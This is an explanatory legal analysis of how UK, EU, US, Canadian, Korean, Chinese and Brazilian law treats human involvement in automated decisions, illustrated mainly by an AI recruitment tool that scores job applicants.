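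In the ICO's example of meaningful involvement, a tool ranks candidates by their answers to interview questions. A recruiter then reviews every score, profile and answer, can consult other material such as CVs, and decides on each candidate herself. At three minutes per application, reviewing 10,000 would take 500 hours. The ICO acknowledges that employers buy these tools to reduce human labour, but it insists that an employer relying on meaningful involvement must provide it for every candidate. Employers that don't want to do this can let the tool decide and apply the safeguards instead.

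The study is limited because the employers volunteered and, as the ICO stresses, it was not an audit or investigation. "Many" and "likely" are also vague terms for a finding about some 30 organisations. Still, employers that volunteer to talk to a regulator are probably more confident than average that they comply, so the problem may well be worse elsewhere. The ICO also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 UK human resources and recruitment professionals reported automating rejections entirely.

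### Why organisations prefer the label "decision support"

An employer that correctly describes its tool as decision support does not have to provide the four safeguards, which include a way to contest automated rejections and staff to reconsider them. Vendors also benefit from this description, because it makes their products look easier to buy. The incentive to use it is strongest where the tool uses sensitive data, since the description can then determine whether the employer may use the tool at all. For other data, the UK reform has probably weakened the incentive, because the law no longer generally prohibits automatic rejection.

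The "decision support" label also distorts the statistics on automated decision-making. *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), the ICO's draft impact assessment for the new guidance, cites a government survey in which 1% of UK businesses handling digital personal data, and 10% of the large ones, reported using automated decision-making in 2024. The ICO notes that many organisations classify their systems as "decision support" or "AI-enabled analytics", and infers that true automated decision-making is rare because many systems retain some human involvement. That inference is hard to reconcile with the recruitment study, in which employers sincerely described their tools as decision support and the ICO concluded that they were mostly wrong.

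Other figures in the assessment have the same weakness. Among organisations that use AI, 84% say they check its outputs, 67% report significant checking, and 2% report no oversight. The manager who glanced at the red candidates could truthfully have said she checked the outputs.

### The gap when a person does take part

Suppose the recruiter reads every file properly, but the score influences her in close cases. Her involvement is meaningful, so the safeguards in Article 22C don't apply. She would have interviewed some of the rejected applicants if their scores had been different, but the article gives them no right to learn about the decision, contest it or have someone reconsider it.

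The Amsterdam rulings left a similar gap in the right to an explanation. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, criticises the court for applying the GDPR's right to information about the logic of automated decisions only to solely automated ones. He points out that an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision taken by a human. He prefers the approach of the Austrian data protection authority, which in 2020 granted a request for this information even though the decision was not solely automated. The EU's AI Act has since added a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk systems, but the Act is not part of UK law.

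For public authorities in England, part of the answer may lie in *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside* (1976). A newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, which select their pupils, and had to organise the selection before the school year began. Teachers threatened not to cooperate. The minister considered the council's plan unreasonable and ordered it to adopt the previous council's scheme for non-selective schools. Lord Diplock, a judge in the House of Lords, asked whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The minister had not informed himself adequately, because he had not established whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without the teachers.

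Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that this duty to inquire applies when officials use AI. If a tool materially influences a decision, the authority should examine the tool's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case, and the more it relies on the tool, the further it should inquire. In *AI in local decision making*, the law firm Browne Jacobson applies the same principle to councils, warning that an authority may struggle to defend its decision if it can't explain the provenance, relevance or quality of key inputs.

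Suppose a council official stops a family's housing support after reading the file and seeing a high fraud score. The family's earnings are irregular, and the council never asked the supplier how often the tool wrongly flags such families. If the score changed the official's decision, the family could plausibly use Huq's argument to claim that the council lacked information central to that decision. If bank statements in the file proved the fraud on their own, the tool's error rate would matter much less.

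The family would still face a high threshold. Huq explains that a 2014 judgment, *Plantagenet Alliance*, leaves the choice of what to investigate primarily to the authority. A court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries made, and it isn't enough that further inquiries would have been sensible. Paul Craig, whose textbook on administrative law Huq discusses, doubts that this standard is sufficient when AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests closer scrutiny where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq replies that the existing standard is adequate, because once an authority relies substantially on a tool, information about the tool's reliability becomes central to a rational decision.

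Huq's reply is convincing where an official relies heavily on a score, but such an official may not be meaningfully involved at all, in which case Article 22C already applies. The duty to inquire adds most where an official exercises real judgement and the score still influences the result, but in those cases a court may find it harder to treat missing information about the tool as central. Zerilli and colleagues' *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* identifies another possible ground of challenge. Public law forbids officials to "fetter" their discretion, for example by following a policy without considering the individual case, and uncritical reliance on an algorithm may breach that rule. This argument is also strongest against officials who hardly think about the case.

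Neither doctrine replaces the safeguards. A person who uses Article 22C can ask the organisation to reconsider, but a *Tameside* claimant has to go to court, and must first find out that a tool was involved. Central government bodies must publish details of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, and the register had more than 100 entries by November 2025, according to the ICO's impact assessment. But a family cannot learn from an entry that the tool scored them. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that people are often unaware that AI is affecting them, and described the UK's laws in this area as "patchy and confused".

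The duty to inquire does have one advantage over Article 22C: it applies before the decision. A council that tests its tool to meet the duty protects everyone the tool scores, including people who would never complain.

But the *Tameside* argument doesn't help applicants rejected by a private company, because the duty binds only public authorities. It may not apply to a council's hiring either, since English courts usually treat employment disputes as matters of contract. If a recruiter was meaningfully involved, an applicant in the UK has no general right to make the employer show that her score was any good. She can still request the personal data the employer holds on her, which should include the score, and she can sue if she suspects discrimination.

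## What does the EU AI Act require of providers and deployers?

The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to build it so that people can oversee it, and the deployer to appoint competent people to do so. In the recruitment example, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. Their duties apply even if a recruiter reads all 7,000 proposed rejections and so keeps the decisions outside Article 22 of the GDPR. For recruitment tools, the duties start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned.

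### Which analysis tools are high-risk

According to *Article 6* on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, a system can be high-risk in two ways. It can be a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, if that product needs an independent conformity assessment. Or it can serve a use listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

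The employment entry covers AI systems for recruiting or selecting people, in particular for targeting job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. A tool that scores 10,000 applications clearly falls under this entry. For less obvious tools, the best guide is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, after the Act's deadline of 2 February. The consultation on the draft ran until 23 July, and the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy. The final version will not be binding, but the national authorities that enforce the Act will probably start from it.

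A tool's classification depends on its intended purpose, which is the use the provider intends, as shown by its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. For example, a vendor might exclude recruitment in the terms of service for a "document analysis" product, but show a recruiter ranking CVs with it in the brochure. The European Commission considers such an exclusion insufficient to avoid high-risk classification. It also treats a product as high-risk if the provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses, especially when those uses are feasible and foreseeable.

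The draft states that human involvement "has no effect on the classification" of a tool as high-risk, because it doesn't change what the tool is for. In one of its examples, a tool that ranks candidates is high-risk even though recruiters can override the ranking, because the ranking is a primary input to their decisions. The evaluation only has to influence the decision appreciably. Describing a tool as "decision support" therefore doesn't change its classification under the AI Act, though an employer may benefit under data protection law if its recruiters are genuinely involved.

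### The four exemptions

A system on the Annex III list is exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence decisions. Article 6(3) lists four kinds of task that qualify, and a provider needs to show only that its system fits one of them. The Commission wants these four categories read narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights.

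A system is exempt if it performs a **narrow procedural task**. The draft's recruitment examples include scheduling interviews and checking a lawyer's bar membership number against the official register. The exemption does not cover tools that evaluate the material, for example by scoring it or sorting it into "useful" and "less useful". A language model that shortens CVs to three lines is a difficult case because it gives no score but in effect treats whatever it omits as less useful. Its vendor would be unwise to rely on this exemption.

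A system is also exempt if it **improves the result of a completed human activity**. For example, a recruiter could write her assessment of an applicant and then have software flag contradictions in it. The software would not be improving her completed assessment if it proposed a substantially different one, or if it produced an assessment before she had formed her own.

The exemption for **detecting patterns in past human decisions** gives software a larger role. An employer could use it to search anonymised hiring records for bias and discover, for example, that its recruiters have started rejecting more people with career breaks. The tool may prompt someone to reconsider a past decision, but only through a proper human review that also looks at what the original assessor considered. It must not infer criteria from earlier decisions and use them to propose new assessments. The exemption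 therefore doesn't cover the example tool that was trained on past hiring data and applies what it learned to new applicants.

Finally, a system is exempt if it performs a **preparatory task**, such as indexing or searching files before the assessment begins. This can include giving the assessor general background information, but not a recommendation about a particular person. The Commission would exempt software that organises the contents of CVs in a database for recruiters to search. But it considers a tool high-risk if it returns a shortlist of people who match criteria the recruiter enters, such as years of experience. The two products may look almost identical to the recruiter, but the difference seems to be whether she searches the records herself or receives a selection. Vendors will probably dispute the boundary.

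A vendor cannot avoid high-risk classification by splitting a tool into harmless parts. If one module extracts qualifications, another compares them with the job description and a third sorts the results, the Commission assesses the modules together. The same applies to AI agents that carry out linked steps towards a high-risk purpose.

### Why profiling removes the exemption

None of the four exemptions applies if the system profiles people. The AI Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which covers predicting an applicant's suitability, so the software company in the example cannot claim an exemption by arguing that its score is only preparatory.

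The profiling rule matters more for tools that detect patterns than for tools that evaluate applicants, which would rarely qualify as procedural or preparatory anyway. In one of the European Commission's examples, a system looks for departures from past hiring practice but also evaluates recruiters' personal characteristics. This is profiling, so the system loses the exemption even though it was meant to check for inconsistency. An employer that wants software to audit its hiring should therefore have it examine the decisions, not the individual recruiters. Grouping people by age or sex without drawing conclusions about them is not necessarily profiling.

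The provider decides for itself whether an exemption applies. It must document its reasons before selling the system and register the system in an EU database, where prospective customers can look it up. National authorities can ask for the documentation, reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. Until an authority reviews the classification, the provider's judgement stands, and neither the provider nor its customers have the duties that apply to high-risk systems.

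### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Article 14 covers the design of the system. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 14* gives the current text, which the 2026 amendments left unchanged.

Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively during use. An employer's oversight policy cannot make up for a tool that lacks the necessary controls.

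**Paragraph 2** makes reducing risk the purpose of oversight, particularly risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. A vendor should therefore not sell an inaccurate tool and rely on recruiters to catch the errors. The paragraph also covers misuse that the provider can reasonably foresee. Even if the instructions tell recruiters to treat scores as advice, the vendor has to consider that busy recruiters may reject everyone below the cut-off without opening their files.

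**Paragraph 3** requires oversight measures to be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. The provider can build measures into the system where this is technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The software company could make the tool hold every rejection letter until a recruiter releases it. It could also instruct the employer to have a second recruiter check applications close to the cut-off. Written instructions cost much less than new features, so some providers will be tempted to leave most of the oversight to deployers. Paragraph 1 limits this, because the system itself must still allow effective oversight.

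**Paragraph 4** lists five abilities that the system must give its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate". They must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
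- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt, with a "stop" button or a similar procedure.

The Act does not prescribe particular features. For the recruitment tool, halting safely presumably means that it sends no more letters and loses no applications. On automation bias, the Act refers only to awareness of the tendency to over-rely on a system's output, and a recruiter can be well aware of that tendency and still follow the score.

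Paragraph 4 also requires only that overseers *can* do these things. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it does not require anyone to examine each application. If the tool sends all 7,000 rejections by itself while a trained supervisor watches the results and can stop the run, the arrangement may well satisfy Article 14, but it breaches Article 22 unless an exception applies. Conversely, recruiters may read every file and decide for themselves, while the tool fails Article 14 because nothing on the screen helps them interpret a score of 31. The AI Act leaves the GDPR's rules intact, so the employer has to satisfy both laws.

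**Paragraph 5** adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement, usually at a distance, by comparing their faces or other biometric data with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover checking that someone is who they claim to be, as when a border gate compares a traveller's face with her passport photograph. However, the European Commission would treat it as remote identification if the gate also searched a criminal database for her face.

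The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border authorities are among the most obvious users of this technology, and their mistakes can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry. If many countries adopt laws that exempt these authorities, the rule will mainly bind other users, such as stadium operators looking for banned supporters.

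### What the employer must do

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. The employer must use the tool according to its instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This list resembles the GDPR's test for meaningful involvement but does not mention time. "Support" can reasonably be read to include time, since a well-trained recruiter with 20 seconds per file lacks the support she needs. The employer may organise its staff as it likes, as long as it carries out the oversight measures the vendor has identified.

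Many organisations have not documented these arrangements. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams tend to point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough. A chart does not show whether the recruiter has learned how the tool fails, or whether she can keep an applicant under consideration without asking her manager.

The 2026 amendments relaxed the more general training duty in Article 4. It used to require providers and deployers of any AI system to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, roughly the knowledge needed to use AI sensibly. Now they only have to take measures that help staff develop it, and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26 still requires the people who oversee a high-risk system to have the necessary competence and training.

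The employer must make sure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's purpose. If the vendor designed the score for CVs and test results together, an employer that uploads only CVs would have trouble defending the scores.

The employer must also monitor the tool while using it. If it has reason to think that the tool may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and promptly inform the vendor or distributor and the authority. For example, if a supervisor notices that the tool rejects applicants over 50 at twice the rate of younger ones, and nothing about the job explains the gap, the employer must act without waiting for proof of discrimination. An employer with thousands of applicants waiting and no other way to screen them may be reluctant to stop, so a realistic oversight plan needs a fallback. After a serious incident,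 such as an infringement of fundamental rights, the employer must immediately inform first the vendor, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

An employer that uses a high-risk system at the workplace must tell the affected workers and their representatives beforehand. It must also tell job applicants if the system makes, or helps make, decisions about them. This closes part of the gap that data protection law leaves when a recruiter is meaningfully involved, because applicants will learn that a tool was used even if a person made the decision. Deployers must also keep logs and, in some cases, explain decisions. A public authority must check that the system is in the EU database and may not use it if it isn't.

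### Who answers for what when a vendor supplies the tool

The Act divides oversight between the provider and the deployer, so each may be tempted to blame the other when something goes wrong. The table shows how this division applies to some likely failures of the recruitment tool.

| What goes wrong | Who answers for it under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Recruiters cannot set aside a score, because the tool has no function for it | The software company |
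| The vendor knows that the tool misreads CVs with two columns but does not tell its customers | The software company |
| The employer gives the oversight job to a temporary worker with no training | The employer |
| The instructions call for a second check near the cut-off, and the employer skips it | The employer |
| A design flaw makes the tool mark down older applicants, and the employer notices but carries on | Probably both, the vendor for the flaw and the employer for not suspending use |

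The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that the Act covers providers that place systems on the EU market, even if they are based outside the EU.

Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the employer can also become the provider if it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies that system, or changes another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. Moving the cut-off from 50 to 55 is presumably ordinary use if the vendor designed the cut-off to be adjustable. Retraining the tool on the employer's own hiring records could well be a substantial modification.

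The change of purpose matters most for general-purpose chatbots. A recruiter can paste CVs into one and ask it to score them from 0 to 100. If the developer has not marketed the chatbot for such uses and has clearly excluded them, the employer has probably changed the chatbot's purpose and taken on all the duties of a provider, including design duties it cannot practically fulfil. If the developer presents the chatbot as fit for any task, the developer may already be the provider of a high-risk system.

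When an employer takes over as provider, the original vendor normally has to help. Under the 2026 amendments, this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. But a vendor that has clearly specified that its system must not become high-risk does not have to provide any of this. The exception is fair to a vendor whose customer ignores a warning, but it also gives vendors a strong reason to exclude recruitment in their terms. An employer that goes ahead anyway then has full responsibility and very little information.

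Such a case could involve two regulators. If the same company developed both the chatbot and the underlying model, the Commission's AI Office generally supervises that company, and a national authority supervises the employer.

### When the rules take effect

The Act's high-risk rules were due to apply to Annex III systems, which include recruitment tools, from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), which entered into force on 27 July, postponed that date to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the rules for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028.

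If a provider has placed a high-risk system on the market or put it into service before the rules start, the Act applies to it only once its design changes significantly. This grace period covers the type and model, not just the individual copy. If the software company sells the first copy of its tool in November 2027, it can sell the same version to another employer in 2029, and neither the company nor that employer will have the duties in Articles 14 and 26. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline. Their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030.

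How much this exemption matters depends on what counts as a significant change. The regulation's preamble is stricter than the article, since it allows sales to continue only "as long as the design of that high-risk AI system remains unchanged". Vendors update software often, and a new underlying model would probably count as a significant change, so many tools may lose their exemption within a year or two. But the rule also gives vendors a reason to put off improvements, because a company that redesigns its screen to help recruiters question a score might have to comply with the whole Act, while a competitor that keeps a poor design stays exempt.

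### Penalties

A deployer that breaches Article 26 risks a fine of up to EUR 15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, as the compliance company Standard Intelligence notes. The same maximum applies to a provider whose system does not meet Article 14. For large companies, the limit is the higher of the two amounts, so an employer with a turnover of EUR 2 billion could be fined up to EUR 60 million.

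The lower amount applies to small and medium-sized companies. The 2026 regulation extended this to small mid-caps, companies that have just outgrown the medium-sized category. A small mid-cap with a turnover of EUR 100 million now risks a fine of at most EUR 3 million, down from EUR 15 million. The regulation also made vendors liable to fines for refusing the help they owe a customer that has become the provider.

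These are maximum amounts, and member states set the detailed rules, which can include warnings and other non-monetary measures. Where the AI Office supervises a company, it can also impose daily payments of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover until the company complies with an order. No authority can fine anyone for breaching Articles 14 or 26 until the high-risk rules apply.

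### The arguments over the delay

Parliament and the Council justified the delay mainly by pointing out that technical standards and official guidance were not ready, and that many countries had not set up the bodies that would enforce the rules. They argued that applying the rules on time would have made compliance much more expensive without good reason.

This argument is a serious one when applied to providers. Article 14 requires "effective" oversight without saying how a vendor can show that its design achieves it, and a company that guesses wrong may have to rebuild its product. The argument is weaker for deployers, because an employer does not need a technical standard to train its recruiters, give them the authority to disagree with the tool, or tell applicants that it uses the tool. Some of the employer's duties do depend on the vendor's instructions, but Parliament and the Council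 could have let the other duties start in August 2026.

The preamble also describes the amendments as simplifying the rules "without reducing the level of protection", which is hard to reconcile with the grace period. The Commission's May draft kept the cut-off for existing systems at 2 August 2026, but the regulation moved it to the new starting date in December 2027. Every recruitment tool that first comes onto the market in the sixteen months between the two dates can now stay outside the rules until its design changes. The loss of protection for applicants scored by those tools could last well beyond December 2027.

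Employers still have legal obligations during this period. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns against reading the amendments as a broad pause. The Act's ban on inferring emotions in the workplace has applied since February 2025 and probably covers software that infers applicants' moods from video interviews. Article 22 of the GDPR applies throughout, regardless of how old the tool is.

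Another postponement is possible, although the new dates are fixed and the Commission is expected under the preamble to have guidance and other support ready in time. If the standards are late again, vendors will be able to use the same argument for delay in 2027 that succeeded in 2026.

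## What do laws outside the EU and the UK require?

Laws outside Europe differ most in how a person's involvement in a decision changes what they require. California's rules on automated decisions don't apply to a tool if a qualified reviewer is involved. In Colorado, an employer that uses a tool has duties even if a recruiter decides every case, and rejected applicants can ask for a human review. Canada's federal government requires people to make its most consequential decisions. Brazil gives people the right to have an automated decision reviewed, but a machine can do the review.

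### California: a real reviewer takes the tool out of scope

California's privacy law also protects job applicants. It applies to for-profit businesses above certain size thresholds, but not to government bodies or many non-profits. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) add rules for businesses that use automated decision-making technology to make significant decisions, including hiring.

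A tool counts as automated decision-making technology only if it replaces human decision-making or "substantially replaces" it, meaning the business uses the output to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision.

If recruiters do this for all 7,000 proposed rejections, the employer does not have to give applicants the notice, opt-out or explanation that the rules otherwise require. The employer still has to provide them if recruiters click "approve" without reading. The test resembles the UK's, except that nobody has to consider how far the decision was reached through profiling.

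The California Privacy Protection Agency first proposed a wider rule. Its *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) also covered technology that substantially "facilitates" human decisions, for instance by supplying a score that a reviewer treats as a key factor. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog complained that without this wording, the right to opt out appears to cover only decisions that fully replace a human's judgment. The group is right that California's rules no longer cover the decision of a recruiter who reads a file properly but still lets the score sway her. It overstates the change, though, because a token approval still doesn't count as human involvement.

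When the law covers a tool, the employer must tell applicants about it in advance and let them opt out. The employer can refuse the opt-out if it lets applicants appeal to a human reviewer who must consider whatever they submit and can overturn the decision.

Under a separate exception for hiring, the employer needs to offer neither an opt-out nor an appeal if it uses the tool solely to assess applicants' ability to do the job, and the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. A Californian employer could therefore reject all 7,000 applicants without anyone looking at their files before or after the decision. The exception sets no accuracy threshold for deciding whether a tool "works". It probably doesn't cover a tool that also predicts how soon someone will leave, because the regulations' definition of performance at work excludes an interest in other jobs.

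Even then, applicants can ask how the tool processed their data, what output it produced about them and how the employer used it. If a person took part but their involvement did not meet the test, the explanation may have to describe what that person did, for example that a recruiter confirmed the rejection without opening the application.

The employer must also assess the risks before it starts using the tool, and record the tool's logic and limitations, how it will use the output, and who approved the assessment. It must keep the assessment for five years or as long as it uses the tool, whichever is longer. An executive must attest to the agency, under penalty of perjury, that the business has carried out its assessments. The first attestations are due by April 2028.

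The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions (California Privacy Protection Agency, *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy*, 2025).

### Colorado: a review after the rejection

Colorado passed a broad AI law in May 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The law was due to start on 1 February 2026, and legislators then moved the date to 30 June, according to Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout*. The governor signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official record, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The 2024 law would have imposed duties to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and its structure was fairly close to that of the EU's AI Act. The replacement focuses on notice,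 records and the rights of people who receive an unfavourable decision.

Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), covers tools that "materially influence" decisions about employment, credit, housing and several other areas. The output must be more than a minimal factor and affect the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. A tool is therefore still covered when a recruiter reads every file, if the scores affect whom she rejects. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls the two states' thresholds "vastly different".

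Colorado's law does not cover software that only summarises or organises information for a human and produces no score, recommendation or other inference that influences the outcome. A language model that shortens CVs to three lines may well fall outside the law, although its vendor could hardly count on an exemption from the AI Act.

The employer must tell applicants about the tool before using it. Within 30 days of a rejection, it must explain in plain language what part the tool played. The applicant can then ask for wrong data to be corrected and for "meaningful human review". The employer has to designate a reviewer who:

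- has the authority to approve, modify or override the decision;
- has training in conducting such reviews;
- considers the relevant primary evidence that is available;
- has enough information about the output's purpose, limitations, inputs and main factors;
- "does not default to the system output".

The rule against defaulting to the output addresses automation bias more directly than Article 14 of the AI Act does. But it is hard to enforce in a single case, because a reviewer who agrees with the tool may have found that it was right. A pattern across many cases would be better evidence. If an employer knew that its tool misread CVs with two columns, and its reviewers still upheld all 350 rejections that applicants contested, the reviewers were probably defaulting to the tool's output.

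The employer must provide this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The 2024 law had required human review where it was technically feasible, which it nearly always is, so applicants have lost some protection. How much depends on the number of requests. An employer that can process 10,000 applications would struggle to argue that 350 reviews are unreasonable. Its argument would be much stronger if all 7,000 rejected applicants asked, because the reviews would take 1,750 hours at 15 minutes each.

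The review can also come too late to help. The explanation can arrive a month after the rejection, and the Act sets no deadline for the review itself, so the employer may have filled the job by the time a reviewer concludes that the applicant deserved an interview. Applicants can't avoid this by refusing automated assessment at the start, because the Act gives them no right to opt out (Wilson Sonsini, *Colorado Legislature Repeals and Replaces Colorado AI Act*, 2026).

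Employers must keep records that show they complied for at least three years after each decision. Vendors must give them instructions for human review and disclose the tool's known limitations. Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the law. Until 2030, he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before he takes action, if he considers it fixable. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the privacy organisation EPIC, criticises the law's many exemptions and the lack of a right to sue.

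The attorney general must adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027, the day the law takes effect. His department published an interim draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least twelve more months on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce. The department had offered only to concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations", and Crenshaw noted that this promise would not bind it later. Crenshaw suggested starting with meaningful human review if the duties have to begin in stages.

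The Chamber also wants to narrow the draft's presumption about when a tool materially influences a decision. This matters most to employers whose recruiters read every file, since they can best argue that the score made no difference. EPIC and two other consumer groups urged the department to strengthen the rules.

A lawsuit by the AI company x.AI could still delay the law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May. In late November, Zweifel-Keegan still gave 1 January as the starting date.

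### Government agencies in the United States and Canada

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), memorandum M-25-21 from the White House Office of Management and Budget, requires US federal agencies to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, for example, someone's access to employment or public services.

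An agency can't avoid this label by having an official sign each decision, because the memorandum applies it with or without human oversight. The "principal basis" test is still narrower than Colorado's. A fraud score that an official weighs equally with bank statements and an interview may influence her decision without being a principal basis for it.

For high-impact uses, agencies must train the people who operate the tool, provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, build in a fail-safe that limits harm. People affected by the decisions must have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". The memorandum doesn't require an official to approve every output. It gives the example of an automatic safety mechanism that has to act too quickly to wait for approval.

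The required paperwork is more about the decision to use the tool than about individual cases. Agencies must test the tool in advance and write an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the tool must review the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk must sign it. The signature makes a named person answerable for the tool, but an applicant can't learn from it who considered her case.

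Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these safeguards, and they must stop using high-impact AI that lacks them. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard if it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to Vought's office within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary. The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so if an agency denies someone a review, that person can't sue based on the memorandum alone.

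Canada's rules for its own departments come closer to specifying when a person must decide. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a department to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a scored questionnaire, before putting a system into production, and to publish the results. The directive applies even when an officer makes the final decision, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

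The questionnaire in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* covers a project's effects on people's rights, health and economic interests, how long a decision lasts, and whether it can be reversed. The answers produce a percentage score that places the project at one of four impact levels, which determine the safeguards. Under Appendix C of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a system at levels I and II may decide without direct human involvement, but at levels III and IV a person must make the final decision.

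A recruitment tool could plausibly fall on either side of that line. Losing one interview is a limited and temporary setback for someone who can apply elsewhere, which suggests level II. The same rejection would matter more if the department were the only employer in a specialised field.

Canada's approach has the advantage of basing the need for human involvement on how serious the decision is, so a department can't escape the directive by adding a superficial review. But departments score their own projects, and a small difference in the score can determine whether anyone has to look at a case. Publishing the answers helps, because outsiders can at least challenge them.

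### South Korea, China and Brazil

South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026. It treats AI as high-impact if it can significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in listed areas, which include hiring and loan screening. Article 34 requires businesses that offer such AI to arrange for human management and supervision, manage risks, prepare to explain results as far as technically possible, and keep documents on their safety measures. Like Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, it doesn't require anyone to examine each case.

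These duties fall on businesses that develop AI or offer products and services based on it. An employer that only uses a tool it bought is probably a "user" under the Act, so the software company would have to provide for supervision, but the employer might have no duty to carry it out. The government also said it would not impose fines for at least the first year. The country's Personal Information Protection Act offers rejected applicants more. Since March 2024, it has let people refuse fully automated decisions that significantly affect their rights, or ask for an explanation.

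Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, has a similar structure. Organisations that use automated decision-making must keep it transparent and its results fair. If a decision has a major effect on someone's rights and interests, that person can demand an explanation and refuse a decision made solely by automated means. After a refusal, a person presumably has to decide, but the article doesn't specify this, or what training, information or authority that person must have. Other articles require the organisation to carry out an impact assessment before automated decision-making begins and to keep the report for at least three years.

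Brazil put a clearer guarantee in its 2018 data protection law but removed it before the law took effect. Article 20 originally gave people the right to have solely automated decisions reviewed "by a natural person", and a presidential measure deleted those words in December 2018. Congress tried to restore human review in 2019, in a paragraph that would have let the data protection authority take account of an organisation's size and the volume of data it processed. President Bolsonaro vetoed the paragraph, arguing that human review would make many companies' business models unworkable, particularly those of start-ups, and would harm the supply of credit. Congress let the veto stand.

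A Brazilian applicant can therefore ask for a review of her rejection, and the employer can answer by running her application through software again. This can help if the tool misread her CV the first time, since a corrected file may get a different score. But if the model wrongly penalises career breaks, a second run will penalise hers again. She can also ask for the criteria and procedures behind the decision. If the employer refuses because of trade secrets, the data protection authority may audit the tool for discrimination.

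The cost argument behind the veto is a serious one, since a lender may make millions of small decisions. It is much weaker if companies must review only the decisions that people ask them to, and Congress's version would also have allowed lighter duties for small companies.

### One design for several laws, and where they diverge

A vendor that sells in several of these places could build the tool to hold each proposed rejection until a named reviewer has decided. The reviewer would see the application itself next to the score and its main factors, could change the outcome, and would record her reasons. A different reviewer could reopen the case later to consider new material from the applicant.

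If used properly, the first review would take the tool outside California's rules and provide the human decision that Canada requires at levels III and IV. It would also keep the employer outside Article 22 of the GDPR, provided the score had not already largely determined the outcome. The second review would meet Colorado's requirement and go beyond Brazil's. The first review is the expensive one, and an employer that recruits only in Colorado could skip it and review only the cases in which applicants ask.

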